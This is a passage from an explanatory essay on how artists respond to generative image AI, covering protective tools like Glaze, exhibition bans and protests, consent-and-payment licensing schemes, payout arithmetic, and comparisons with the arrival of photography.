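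The protection has not lasted well. Little more than a year after Glaze's release, Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested it and two similar programs in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They found that simple steps, such as enlarging the pictures with an ordinary upscaling tool, made it possible to imitate the artist again. *LightShed* (2025), by Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, describes a program that recognised Nightshade-treated pictures with 99.98 per cent accuracy and could remove the changes.

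New versions of Glaze can't protect pictures that people have already downloaded, and anyone who kept a copy can wait for a better removal tool. Glaze and Nightshade may still deter a careless scraper or a casual imitator, but an artist would be unwise to post a picture online only because they had treated it with Glaze.

### Markets, conventions and competitions

Refusers have had more success in places that artists run or supply. Vault, an artists' collective in Belfast, banned AI-generated art and products from its Christmas market in 2025. The organisers argue that AI cannibalises the work of low-paid creative people (The Star, *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market*, 2025).

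San Diego Comic-Con, one of the largest comics conventions in the world, used to allow AI images in its art show if exhibitors labelled them and did not sell them. In January 2026, after artists objected, it banned any work made partly or wholly with AI from the show. In 2023, World Press Photo, which runs a leading news photography competition, planned to admit AI-generated images to one category, but dropped the plan within days when photographers protested.

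The Vault ban covers sales, while Comic-Con's rule also excludes work made only partly with AI. Organisers must decide where editing ends and generation begins, and often depend on what exhibitors tell them. This question also causes disputes at small galleries. Poli (2026), in *Filter or faux paus?*, reports that the Massachusetts artist Christine Texiera withdrew her paintings and notecards from the Fiddleheads Gallery because she disagreed with its policies on altered photographs.

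### Protests at galleries

Galleries and auction houses have been less willing to give way. In February 2025, Christie's went ahead with an auction devoted to art made with AI despite an open letter of protest. Smithsonian magazine's *Artists Sign Open Letter Protesting Christie's Upcoming All-A.I. Art Auction* reports that more than 6,000 artists signed the letter, which accused AI companies of "mass theft". The concept artist Karla Ortiz, one of the first to sign, told Michigan Public (2025) that Christie's "just doesn't care about artists". Magyar Nemzet's *Több százan tiltakoznak egy AI-művészeti kiállítás ellen, a múzeum mégsem hátrál meg* (2026) reports that hundreds of people protested in October 2026 against an exhibition involving AI by the American digital artist Beeple, but the museum did not back down.

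The Belfast dispute began with Sheridan's *Galatea*, a series of AI-generated images about a man's failed romance with his robot girlfriend. Belfast Exposed, a photography gallery, exhibited it in a show by nine photography graduates of Ulster University. Sheridan presented the series as satire, meant to raise the question of whether AI makes misogyny worse or only reflects it. Photographers and artists, including Chloe Austin and Brendan Harkin, objected that AI-generated work did not belong in a photography gallery. Campaigners demanded the work's removal and an apology, and called for a boycott.

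Deirdre Robb, the gallery's chief executive, defended the work. According to Creative Bloq's *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* (2026), the gallery issued a statement on 22 July saying that the views and approaches in the show were the artists' own. Two days later, the gallery held a public discussion with Robb, two members of the Northern Ireland Assembly and the director of Sheridan's course. This was the day after the show was scheduled to close, according to Belfast Photo Festival's *Beneath The Surface* (2026).

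Artists have long defended difficult art as satire, and Sheridan's subject did give him a reason to use AI. But someone who refuses AI can answer that he could have criticised the technology without using a generator trained on other people's pictures. His critics objected to how he made the work, and its message could not settle their objection.

At the National Portrait Gallery in London, the artist Es Devlin avoided much of this difficulty. She and Google's arts laboratory trained an AI model on her own drawings. From May 2026, visitors could photograph themselves and see the model turn the photo into a moving chalk-and-charcoal portrait, which then joined a collective picture on the wall. In The Star's *UK artist seeks selfies for AI-generated 'national portrait'* (2026), Devlin imagines all 55 million British adults in one picture, and in Google's *Es Devlin's 'A National Portrait' for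 the National Portrait Gallery*, a Google executive calls the participants co-authors.

Creative Bloq's *The National Portrait Gallery is hosting AI portraits* (2026) describes artists as likely to be uneasy but mentions no boycott or campaign for removal. Its author, the journalist Tom May, judged the project ethical on balance but worried that such a respected gallery might make less careful uses of AI seem normal. Devlin's project answers the objections about consent and is also meant to bring strangers together. But sitters face a camera instead of an artist, so anyone who values portraiture as a meeting between two people still has a reason to object.

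May also wrote the article about Belfast, in which he names four other prominent AI exhibitions that drew no comparable backlash. Two were by Refik Anadol, whose studio had compiled 35 million architectural images to train its model. May contrasts this with scraping, although he doesn't say whether the photographers had agreed to the use of their work. The source of the training images seems to affect how angry people get, but the setting may too, since Sheridan showed finished AI images in a gallery devoted to photography.

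Some objections also concern an image's subject. Xtra Magazine's *Why is there an AI-generated image in a queer photography exhibit?* questions the Getty Museum's decision to include a picture by Matías Sauter Morera in a history of queer photography. The picture re-imagines cowboys in Costa Rica who had sexual encounters with young gay men in the 1970s.

### Does one person's refusal change anything?

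One artist's refusal hardly affects the models. Stable Diffusion would be much the same without any one illustrator's portfolio, and someone could add the style later by fine-tuning. Refusal has not stopped AI from spreading either. After the OFFF design festival in Barcelona, Creative Boom described a grudging recognition among creative people that AI is now part of everyday working life.

Some people who refuse generative AI don't justify their choice by its effects. The artist who felt that she had betrayed her values thought she had taken part in something she considered wrong, even though she didn't think that one question to ChatGPT had put a writer out of work. She would have reason to avoid ChatGPT even if everyone else kept using it.

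Others hope to act together, but the results have been mixed. Comic-Con and World Press Photo changed their rules quickly, while Christie's and the museum showing Beeple did not. Comic-Con's art show needs artists and World Press Photo needs photographers, but Christie's mainly needs sellers and bidders, and few of the 6,000 people who signed the letter were likely to be either. These few cases suggest that refusal works best against organisations that depend on the people refusing.

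Customers can have that power too. PC Gamer's *My best friend recently taught me an important lesson about AI pessimism* points to players' anger over a six-fingered zombie Santa in *Call of Duty* and apparent AI art in the card game *Hearthstone*. It also notes that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now lets those sites block or charge AI scrapers. A blocking service used by many websites can do more to stop scraping than one artist's "do not scrape" notice.

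### What refusing costs

The freelance designer who wrote to Creative Boom feared that speaking out against generative AI would drive away clients. Several designers replied that it attracts the right clients. Max Hofert said his studio was booming and was "100% anti-generative AI, and loud about it". The designer and illustrator Mel Langton argued, "If you try to appeal to everyone, you'll appeal to no one," and said her views would attract people who shared them.

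Others advised against making opposition part of a public identity. Nvard Yerkanian, a graphic designer and illustrator, thought it more effective to show clients the value of human work than to campaign against AI. Some warned that designers who reject AI outright may be unprepared as the industry changes, and compared them to people who once resisted Photoshop and digital photography. Weston Sanders, who is outspoken about disliking generative AI in his design job, accepted that refusal might mean losing a client or a project and compared it to turning down badly paid work.

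These replies are weak evidence that refusal is safe. None of the designers quoted describes losing a client for refusing, but people whose businesses had failed were less likely to answer. The risk probably depends a good deal on who is paying, since employers were more enthusiastic about AI than freelancers' clients in the Carnegie Mellon survey. A freelance book illustrator may lose little by refusing, and could lose far more if caught using a generator. A salaried designer whose manager expects AI drafts may lose their job by refusing.

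The queer artists' study can't show how many people could afford that choice, because nearly all its participants had other ways to make a living. But refusers don't have to show that their choice costs them nothing. If generators do take work from artists, using them also costs artists income, and much of that loss falls on the user's colleagues.

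## The case for use with consent, credit and payment

Some artists would accept image generators on the conditions of consent, credit and compensation, which campaigners call the "3 Cs". *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) traces the phrase to Monica Boța-Moisin, who coined it in 2017 for a campaign to protect the cultural property of Indigenous peoples. The phrase does not specify how a company would meet these conditions.

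### What creative workers ask for

Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 people who earn money from creative work: seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers. They recruited participants through personal contacts and Fiverr, a site for hiring freelancers. The participants' average age was under 29. The interviews show what consent, credit and payment mean to people these conditions would affect, but they can't show how common each view is.

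Almost everyone wanted companies to ask before training on their work, to explain how they would use it and for how long, and to allow time for a decision. Some would agree now but refuse later. One programmer was fairly comfortable because the tools were still weak, but expected to be much more reluctant once they could threaten his job prospects. Kyi and colleagues therefore recommend asking again as the technology advances. They also recommend leaving earlier training in place, so an artist who later refuses could withhold new work but not withdraw work already used for training.

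Employees are in a weaker position. A software engineer said that staff could not really tell their company not to train on their code. Several interviewees didn't mind this, because they felt detached from what they made at work. One product designer didn't much care about training on designs he made for work but said he would be "mad" if a company used something he had made for himself.

All 20 wanted payment. Many employees thought their salary was enough while they stayed in the job, but wanted more if the company kept using their work after they left.

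They agreed least about credit. Some wanted it, some thought nobody would recognise their names, and some employees thought the credit belonged to their company. Others feared being linked to pictures they had no control over, such as far-right propaganda. A scheme that published every contributor's name would therefore harm some of the people it was meant to honour.

Payment looks less popular in the 2023 survey answers that Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein analysed. Only about a third of their 252 artists chose any form of it. A quarter chose one of three versions of revenue sharing, and 9 per cent wanted a flat fee. The most common answer was no payment but no for-profit use, so paying those artists would not secure their permission for such use. Kyi and colleagues' interviewees don't seem to have been offered that option.

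Some novice artists also set conditions for using AI. For *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025), Peng, Qian and colleagues interviewed 13 novice artists in the United States, only three of whom listed any AI tool they used. The team then built six prototypes and discussed them in workshops with 13 novices, some from the first group. One participant would not use AI tools unless the contributing artists had given permission, and another would feel comfortable only if companies paid those artists fairly. The participant who required permission had enjoyed an accidental result from a prototype that ran on an OpenAI image model. This artist liked what the tool could do but objected to how companies make such tools, an objection that consent and payment are meant to address.

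### Opting out

Under an opt-out scheme, a company may use a work unless its maker objects. The oldest way to object is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the parts automatic programs should not visit. It dates from 1994 and has no setting for AI training. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) compare it with newer proposals in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*. Cloudflare's Content Signals let a site state separate preferences for AI training and AI output. AI Preferences, a draft internet standard, adds a preference for search and can apply to a single page or picture. TDMRep lets rights holders write their own conditions, even inside the picture file.

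Finer settings don't help much if scrapers ignore them. Hutiri and colleagues cite research finding that scrapers comply less as the instructions get stricter, and that some pose as programs that are allowed wider access. Researchers found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large collection of training data. Artists often don't control the settings. For example, an illustrator who posts on a portfolio site can't edit that site's robots.txt.

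Opt-outs are also hard to apply to copies that other people publish. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who runs the campaign group Fairly Trained, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025) that choirs buy his sheet music, perform it and broadcast the recordings, and that he has no chance to opt those recordings out. An illustrator has the same difficulty with work on a client's website or in a fan's repost.

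Newton-Rex also ran an opt-out scheme at an AI company, and fewer than 10 per cent of eligible people opted out. He attributes this to missed emails and confusion about what was at stake. Some of the others may not have minded, but the figure doesn't show how many, which is a good reason not to count silence as agreement. Artists who do object may not succeed either. The photographer Robert Kneschke asked LAION to remove his photographs from its collection and received a demand for $1,000, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023).

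The British government's opt-out proposal drew little support in its consultation. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) report in *Dream Machine* that 88 per cent of the 10,112 responses submitted through the consultation's website wanted companies to license work in all cases, and 3 per cent supported the government's preferred model. People chose whether to respond, so these figures are better evidence of how strongly opponents felt than of public opinion.

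Hutiri and colleagues, who work for Sony's AI research arm, propose checking for consent later, when somebody requests a picture. Software would stop the generator from drawing on a person's work, style or likeness unless the request met conditions set by the rights holder, such as allowing classroom use but not advertising. This suits artists who object to some uses and welcome others, though Hutiri and colleagues have worked out the details only for music. It would also depend on the company running the check, because a person who downloads a generator can remove it. A user who describes a style without naming anybody may also get past the check.

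### Opting in, alone or through a society

Under opt-in, a company uses a work only if its maker agrees, which usually means a contract. Newton-Rex told the committee that the publisher HarperCollins had licensed books to AI companies for $5,000 each, and that Stability AI, where he used to work, had licensed 800,000 songs for a share of revenue. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026), AI developers signed more than 79 licensing agreements between March 2023 and February 2025. Only well-funded companies can license work this way, and they deal mostly with large suppliers.

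The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, objects that separate agreements with every copyright holder would cost too much. A rough calculation supports this. Ren and colleagues put Stable Diffusion's training set at 600 million pictures. If each picture needed one minute of paperwork, which is probably too low, clearing them all would take 10 million hours, or a year's work for 5,000 people. One agreement can cover an artist's whole portfolio, which would cut the total considerably, but somebody would still have to find the artists.

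Collective licensing avoids most of this work. The Copyright Licensing Agency in Britain already sells organisations a single licence to copy from a huge range of publications. It can't trace who owns every copied extract, so it shares the revenue among all the relevant rights holders through member societies. One of these, the Design and Artists Copyright Society, represents 150,000 visual artists. Artists claim their share once a year through its Payback scheme. An AI developer could likewise pay one fee for a licence covering every artist who had joined.

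Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, call collective management societies "uniquely equipped" to help creators earn money from AI. The Copyright Clearance Center, which published the paper, sells a collective AI licence in the United States and would gain if governments and companies accepted this view.

Pictures have proved harder to license this way than text. The Copyright Licensing Agency designed its AI training licence for text only. Reema Selhi of DACS told the Lords committee in December 2025 that her society and PICSEL, the other visual artists' society, had not joined the licence because they could not tell where an AI company had found a given image. The same painting might appear in a book, on a gallery's website and in a visitor's photograph. Without a list of sources, a society can't work out which use the fee should cover or whom to pay.

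Buyers are also scarce. In a DACS survey of 1,000 artists, 84 per cent said they would license their work if companies paid them. DACS approached almost every company that makes image generators, and many said they would wait to see what the government did. None wanted to pay for its bank of about 200,000 high-quality images, and Selhi thought they expected to get similar pictures free. Training sets contain hundreds of millions of images, so these refusals are weak evidence that companies would reject a licence covering most artists, but they do suggest that paperwork is not the only obstacle. Newton-Rex said he knew of investors who had turned down companies because they licensed their data and so had higher costs than their competitors.

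A voluntary scheme covers only the artists who hear about it and join. Wolters Kluwer points out that small, independent creators are the least likely to do so and the most exposed to competition from AI. A compulsory scheme would cover and pay everyone, but artists could no longer refuse, so it would not satisfy the roughly one in five who wanted no for-profit use at all. The legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun propose a compromise that combines an easier opt-out with a levy on AI companies. Another legal scholar, Matthew Sag, doubts that any collective payment scheme can work on the scale of the internet.

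### Stock-image companies and Adobe Firefly

Licensing is easier for stock image companies, because contributors sign the company's terms when they upload their pictures. The company can then license millions of pictures in one deal.

Shutterstock began selling collections of pictures for AI training in 2021 and announced a partnership with OpenAI in October 2022. It says contributors receive an average of 20 per cent of the revenue, in proportion to how much of their material each collection contains. Shutterstock relied on a general clause in its terms that let it develop new products, and it didn't let contributors opt out until January 2023. Contributors who opt out are excluded from future collections but can't withdraw pictures already sold.

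Adobe Firefly is the best-known generator built on licensed pictures. According to Adobe's guide for contributors, the company trained the first commercial version on Adobe Stock images, openly licensed material and works whose copyright had expired. This choice of training data addresses one of the main complaints against Stable Diffusion. Kyi and colleagues found that the designers and visual artists they studied preferred tools of this kind.

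But contributors did not opt in to Firefly in the ordinary sense. Adobe says its existing terms already allowed it to train the model on their work, and it offers no opt-out for Adobe Stock content. A contributor commenting on one of its announcements (Adobe, 2024) asked why there was no opt-out. Artists who object can stop uploading, but they also give up the sales.

Adobe pays contributors a yearly bonus. Adobe (2023) based the first one on how many approved images a contributor had ever submitted and how many licences those images had sold in the past year, giving licences more weight. It paid the fourth on 17 September 2026, counting material it had considered for training in the previous year. Adobe decides the amounts and doesn't guarantee them. In *Adobe firefly bonus programme in 2025* (2025), a user labelled a community expert on Adobe's forum wrote that the company had never revealed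 a precise formula.

The payments seem to be small. RedShark News reported that contributors on forums mentioned receiving around $400 for 10,000 photographs in 2025, or about four cents each. In 2026 Adobe lowered its minimum payout from $25 to $1 for three months for people who received the bonus, which suggests that many bonuses were under $25.

The 2026 bonus also covers AI-generated pictures that Adobe considered for training. If a contributor made such a picture with a generator trained on scraped art, Firefly could learn indirectly from artists who may not have agreed to it, even if the picture itself was properly licensed.

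### What a fund would pay each artist

Critics of payment schemes say each artist would receive a trivial amount, and the first payments from Shutterstock's fund support this claim. Kneschke asked 58 other photographers what they had received in May 2023, and the median was $0.0069 per image. A photographer with the median portfolio of 2,112 images would have earned about $15. Kneschke multiplied the median rate by the 615 million images in Shutterstock's library and estimated the total at $4.24 million. This figure is rough because it treats the whole library as eligible. He thought two-thirds of a cent per image, twice a year, was not fair compensation.

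A much larger fund would not change this by itself. Assume that AI companies paid $100 million a year, more than 20 times Kneschke's estimate, to the makers of 600 million training pictures. An equal share for each picture would be

$100,000,000 ÷ 600,000,000 = $0.17

An illustrator with 200 pictures in the training data would get about $33 a year. Paying that illustrator $1,000 would take a fund of $3 billion.

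This is why advocates look for other ways to divide the money. The table applies four rules to the same assumed fund and the same illustrator. The illustrator's share of prompts and the number of claimants are also assumptions, the latter based on the number of artists DACS represents.

| How to divide $100 million | Illustrator with 200 pictures receives |
|---|---|
| Equally among all 600 million pictures | $33 |
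| Equally among pictures containing art, about a third of the total | $100 |
| Equally among 150,000 artists who make a claim | $667 |
| Half equally among all pictures, half to artists whom users name in prompts, with this illustrator named in 1 of every 100,000 such prompts | $517 |

Each payment rule favours some people over others. Paying only for art would leave out most photographers. A claims system would pay applicants partly with money earned by people who never hear of the system. Paying artists for being named in prompts would make a few famous ones rich and give nothing extra to an illustrator whom nobody names. Adobe's weighting towards sales rewards pictures that customers buy, whether or not those pictures helped much in training the generator.

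The size of the fund is also negotiable. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. A levy of one cent on each would raise about $2 billion a year if people kept making as many, and the illustrator with 200 pictures would then receive nearly $700 even under the equal split. Nobody could live on that, but it isn't trivial. However, a company would probably pass on the cost, and people might then make fewer images.

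### Measuring what one picture contributed

A more exact scheme would pay artists according to how much their pictures helped the generator. Economists have a standard way of dividing a joint result, called the Shapley value. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount the result improves when they join, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

In an invented example, two illustrators have similar styles. A generator trained on either one's pictures scores 60, one trained on both scores 70, and one trained on neither scores 0. Adding the first illustrator's pictures raises the score by 60, and adding the second's raises it by 10. Either illustrator could come first, so each has a Shapley value of 35, the average of the two increases. The values add up to the full 70, and neither illustrator gains from having come first.

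Calculating each contributor's share exactly requires training a separate generator for every possible group of contributors, and 20 contributors form more than a million groups. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) avoids this retraining by estimating the results from one finished generator. Its tests included Stable Diffusion with Post-Impressionist paintings. The method in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) is quick and uses little storage, but it only ranks the training pictures by their influence on an image, so it can't show whether the top-ranked painting deserves half the fee or a thousandth of it.

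Even with better measurement, people would still disagree about fairness. Hutiri and colleagues note that a work's value to people doesn't directly correspond to its value as training data. A plain, well-captioned photograph of a chair might be more useful for training a generator than a painting that took a year. Companies can also train new models on pictures generated by earlier ones, which makes the link to the original artists very hard to trace.

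### Whether licensed generators still replace artists

Some object that even a licensed generator takes artists' commissions. In response, Adobe (2024) argued that letting customers adjust stock pictures with AI would make them more likely to license those pictures, which would raise contributors' earnings. Adobe also pays selected contributors extra to supply particular kinds of picture. These measures could help people who sell stock images, but they do little for an illustrator who lives on commissions.

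Paying creators could even make their replacement by AI worse, according to *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a mathematical model of a site where customers can buy a picture from one of two creators, one better than the other, or generate a picture that fits their taste exactly. The site sets one price for the creators' pictures and another for generated ones.

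If the site pays nothing for training, the weaker creator stays only while her pictures sell, and if she leaves, the generator loses her work. The site therefore keeps the price of human-made pictures low enough for her to go on selling. If the site instead shares its AI revenue with the creators, that income is enough to keep her there, so the site can raise the price of human-made pictures and let customers move to the generator. Her sales fall to zero, although the generator is no better or cheaper than before. Each creator earns more in total, but customers are worse off. As AI improves, the site that shares revenue keeps losing human sales until the generator serves the whole market.

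This result is theoretical and not based on sales data. It also assumes that creators can take their pictures out of the generator by leaving, and that the generator would earn nothing without them. A company that has already scraped the pictures has no such reason to protect anyone's sales, so the model doesn't show that unpaid scraping is better for artists. It does show that artists can have an income without new work. An artist who mainly wants to pay the rent may be content to live off old pictures, but one who wants to go on drawing for customers would lose what matters most to them.

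Consent doesn't settle this either, because a company needs permission only from enough artists to train its generator. Ren and colleagues trained a generator on photographs and then on a few dozen paintings, which suggests that the number may be small. An illustrator who refuses could still lose commissions to a generator trained on other people's work with their permission, and would get no share of the fund.

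Selhi hopes for licences that give artists more say. A fashion house might pay to fine-tune a generator on one contemporary artist's collection, for instance, or a gallery might let visitors play with images based on an artist's work. The artist could set a price and limits, or turn the job down. These deals suit artists whose style a client already wants, and most working illustrators are not in that position.

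## The case for generative AI as a creative tool

Enthusiasts for image generators usually start with what artists can do with them. The fullest statement of this view before today's generators existed was *Can Computers Create Art?* (Hertzmann, 2018). Aaron Hertzmann, an Adobe researcher who has exhibited his own art, argues that people make art and computers help them do it. He expected AI to give artists new tools and styles, as earlier inventions had.

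One of his examples is the early days of computer animation, when the Lucasfilm graphics group that later became Pixar tried to interest Disney's animators in the technology. The animators feared for their jobs, and Alvy Ray Smith, one of the group's founders, remembered telling them that "it's just a tool". Computer animation turned out to need many skilled workers, including animators. The example is less reassuring for illustrators, because an animator still had to direct a character's movements, whereas a generator returns a finished picture from one sentence.

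### Trying more ideas

Pete Woodbridge runs DreamLab, a studio of about fifty people in north-west England that uses the major AI programs in its production work. In *Dream Machine*, Woodbridge and O'Hare call AI "an assistive instrument that amplifies human creativity". Woodbridge thinks that drawing, lighting, modelling and editing skills have been the bottleneck in professional creative work for a century, and that once software makes them cheap, artists will mainly sell taste, intent and a willingness to take risks. That would be much better news for a director with more ideas than staff than for someone who makes a living drawing other people's ideas.

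Woodbridge has a stake in the technology, because DreamLab tests unreleased software for World Labs, an AI company. But he also reports that Charles Cecil, who runs the games studio behind *Broken Sword*, called AI "an expensive mistake". Only 22 per cent of UK visual arts businesses have adopted generative AI, against 51 per cent across the wider creative sector, according to a government-published report that Art Basel cites.

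The practical attraction is that designers can try ideas quickly and with little effort. With the fastest generators, a designer can look at ten rough versions of a poster in a minute and throw them all away. The pictures don't have to be usable. *When Discourse Stalls* (van der Maden, van der Burg and colleagues, 2025) describes an architecture firm whose AI renderings included curved stair landings that defied engineering and balustrades attached to floors that did not exist. The firm's senior architects dismissed the designs as unreliable. Still, parts of an impossible building can suggest ideas for a real one.

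Some artists want help with ideas but don't want software to make the picture. The novices whom Peng and colleagues interviewed asked for quicker access to references, previews of how references might combine, feedback, and help in learning new techniques. *Artly* (2026) describes a tool that gives digital artists feedback. Many participants in its study said it was the first time they had experienced AI as support rather than as a potential threat. The tool's developers ran the study, and artists who agree to try AI feedback may be more open to it than most. Still, the result suggests that some of artists' hostility to AI is directed at software that takes over the drawing.

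### Making pictures without drawing

*The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) calls image generation "the new photography" because it opens picture-making to people who lack the talent or training to draw. The argument is strongest for people whom ordinary tools exclude. Inaccessible tools and materials make embroidery difficult for many disabled people, for example. In *Case Study of GAI for Generating Novel Images for Real-World Embroidery* (2025), a disabled-led team with varying access needs used generative AI to make images for embroidery and examined its limits as well as its uses. An image generator removes an obstacle for makers who can stitch a design but can't easily draw one.

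Generative AI also lets blind and partially sighted people ask questions about an image and get an answer at once, as *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) points out. The same paper notes that generated images repeat old stereotypes of disabled people, such as the inspirational figure or the person longing for a cure. A disabled artist who wants to show an ordinary life may have to work against the patterns in the model.

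Many disabled artists oppose generative AI. About 90 of the artists who disliked it in the Carnegie Mellon workplace survey were disabled. The sample leaned towards critics, so it doesn't show what most disabled artists think, but it does refute the idea that opposing AI means siding against disabled artists. The accessibility argument also doesn't depend on scraping. A generator trained on licensed pictures would serve the embroiderers too, and their need for one gives a company no reason to replace its illustrators.

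Another worry is that generative AI will lead people who draw to stop. In a set of short essays by Avdeeff, Benn and colleagues on the blog Aesthetics for Birds, the philosopher Lindsay Brainard imagines Sage, a student who loves drawing and hopes to become an illustrator. Sage discovers Midjourney, decides that the world no longer needs her pictures, and switches to accounting. She is happy, but Brainard finds the story sad because a drawing reveals what its maker notices and values, and a generator has no self to reveal. Brainard's argument applies less to someone who never drew and now makes pictures with AI, since that person hasn't given anything up.

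### New kinds of pictures

Supporters also expect generators to produce work that no other medium could. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022) compares them with digital art, which provoked a heated argument over whether it would devalue traditional art and then became a medium of its own. Shahryar Nashat's *Reverse Rorschach*, for example, turns biometric data into inkblot-like images that keep changing.

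In *Generative Style*, Elcott and Trombley (2024) show what an artist or historian can do by training a model instead of only prompting one. They asked a commercial generator for a farmer by Dorothea Lange, who photographed rural America in the 1930s, and got a blandly attractive picture that they thought fit for a wine label. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about a thousand of Lange's photographs, and separately on more than 1,400 by Gordon Parks, all in the public domain. The new pictures had frayed hats, hard shadows and visible film edges that were not in the prompt. The Parks model also kept placing workers high in the frame, as though the camera were below them. Elcott and Trombley found the same low viewpoint throughout Parks's government photographs, although he did not discuss it in a book on portraits he wrote soon afterwards.

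They harshly criticize prompting, which they compare to using a Kodak Brownie, the cheap camera that left all the technical work to the company. They also worry that convincing imitations will discourage people from taking real photographs.

### What photography did to painters

Supporters most often defend image generators by comparing them with the camera. In 1839 Louis Daguerre and William Henry Fox Talbot each introduced a practical way of taking photographs. Until then, anyone who wanted a realistic picture of the world needed an artist. Hertzmann describes three positions in the decades of argument that followed. Many people thought a picture made by a machine could not be art. Others thought photographs were useful to artists for reference but inferior to painting. A third group expected photography to become as significant an art as painting.

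*AI Art is Theft* quotes the poet Charles Baudelaire as writing in 1859 that photography had become "art's most mortal enemy". It also quotes an anonymous critic who insisted in 1865 that a labour of love needed "something beyond mere mechanism".

The critic's full article, The New Path's *Art and Photography*, is milder than the extract suggests. The New Path was a New York journal devoted to truth in art, and the critic was answering people who thought photographs had made it pointless for artists to record nature. The critic argued that because photographic paper is far darker than the sun, a photograph compresses nature's range of light and loses delicate forms in the shadows, while a painter can distribute a limited range more carefully. But the critic admitted that no human hand could match the delicacy of the tones a photograph did capture, and recommended photographs as an aid to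 drawing. Illustrators today who use AI images only for reference take a similar position. The critic's technical complaint lost force as cameras improved, and objections to AI art that depend on errors such as extra fingers will lose force as the models improve.

Portrait painters had good reason to worry about photography. Before it, people gave and carried miniatures, tiny painted portraits, as they later did snapshots. The Royal Academy's exhibition in the first year of Queen Victoria's reign showed more than 200 miniatures by some thirty artists, according to Quennell's *The English Miniature* (1982). By the late 1850s miniatures were rare there, according to Lester's *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*, and many miniaturists were tinting black-and-white photographs for a living. Henry Collen, the Queen's own miniature painter, became a professional photographer. In New York, Henry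 Colton Shumway, whose miniatures had sold for $300 at the height of his career, turned to colouring daguerreotypes. Henri Le Secq, a painter and photographer, said in 1863 that photography had "killed portraiture especially, once the livelihood of the artist".

Enthusiasts founded a society for miniature painting in 1896, and its annual exhibition now shows around 700 works. But this revival came some forty years after the collapse, too late for most of the painters who had lost their trade.

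Painting as a whole fared much better. *Unlimited Editions* (2025) describes how photography freed painters to pursue both casual, true-to-life scenes and abstraction. James McNeill Whistler thought that if copying a tree or a flower were enough, the photographer would be the king of artists. Edvard Munch was not afraid of photography "as long as it cannot be used in heaven and in hell". Hertzmann considers the camera one of the main causes of modern art.

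Photographers meanwhile campaigned for recognition. From about 1885 the Pictorialists posed their subjects like figures in paintings, softened their prints in the darkroom, and organised societies and juried exhibitions. In 1910, 71 years after Daguerre's invention, the Albright Gallery in Buffalo held the first photography exhibition at an American art museum. Hertzmann predicts that AI will follow the same course. He remarks that no one seems to regret the loss of silhouettes and other older kinds of portrait. That may be true now, but the people who made those portraits are unlikely to have agreed.

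### Where the comparison fails

Image generators depend on existing pictures, including the work of people who now compete with them. Daguerre's process recorded light from the sitter and would have worked just as well if nobody had ever painted a portrait. Today's illustrators therefore have a grievance that miniature painters lacked when photography arrived, though whether the training is wrong is a separate dispute.

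The camera was good at likeness, so painters could turn to mood, strong colour and abstraction. But an image generator can imitate a loose watercolour or an abstract canvas as well as a realistic scene, and fine-tuning can add a new style. *Advances in Art* (2026) similarly argues that photography challenged the ideal of faithful depiction, while AI also challenges the ideals of novelty and personal expression.

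Elcott and Trombley think the comparison fails for photography too. A photograph has a physical connection to the thing in front of the lens, but an AI-generated "photograph" is a picture of patterns in data, which they say is closer to a bar graph. *AI Art is Theft* adds that people often defend automation because it takes over dull, dirty or dangerous tasks, whereas generative AI takes over an activity that many people value for its own sake.

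The history still weakens the argument that an AI picture can't be art because a machine did most of the work. *AI Art is Theft* warns against relying on that argument, even though the paper concludes that most generators are built on stolen labour.

### What artists gain

*Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee, 2024) is the largest early study of working practice, covering more than 4 million works by over 50,000 people on an art-sharing platform. Zhou and Lee report that artists who adopted image generators produced about 25 per cent more work, and that their favourites per view rose by about 50 per cent over time. The artists' most unusual subjects became more unusual, but their average subject became less so, and their visual style became less novel both at its most unusual and on average. The artists chose whether to adopt AI, so other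 differences between people may explain some of the gain, and favourites measure popularity rather than quality.

An experiment by Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues was less encouraging. They asked people to come up with designs using Midjourney, Google Image Search or no aid. According to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), the Midjourney group's designs were less varied and less original than those of the other two groups. Participants often copied features of the AI images, a problem psychologists call design fixation, in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of something different. The two studies are compatible, since an artist can publish more pictures that people like while exploring a narrower range of designs.

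The design of the software matters, not only access to AI. *Scanvas* (2026) describes a tool for exploring and combining ideas within a generated "design space", a structured set of possible solutions. Experts rated ideas produced with the tool significantly higher than ideas from the baseline condition. Users gave it an average rating above 5.7 out of 7 for every aspect of creative support. In a separate test, the tool's automatic idea generator did better than versions with parts removed.

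### When everyone's work looks alike

Even if AI improves each person's work, it may make everyone's work more similar. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found in an experiment with short stories that writers who used AI became more creative individually, but their stories resembled one another more. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* summarises the experiment. If ten illustrators ask AI for ideas and all receive the same good suggestion, each may draw a better picture than before, but an art director will see ten versions of one idea.

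Researchers usually measure this with an embedding model, a program that turns each idea's text into a list of numbers, so that ideas with similar meanings point in similar directions. The diversity of *n* ideas is then their average distance from one another:

D = [2 ÷ n(n − 1)] × Σ (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between two ideas, and the sum covers every pair. A pair adds 0 if its ideas point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

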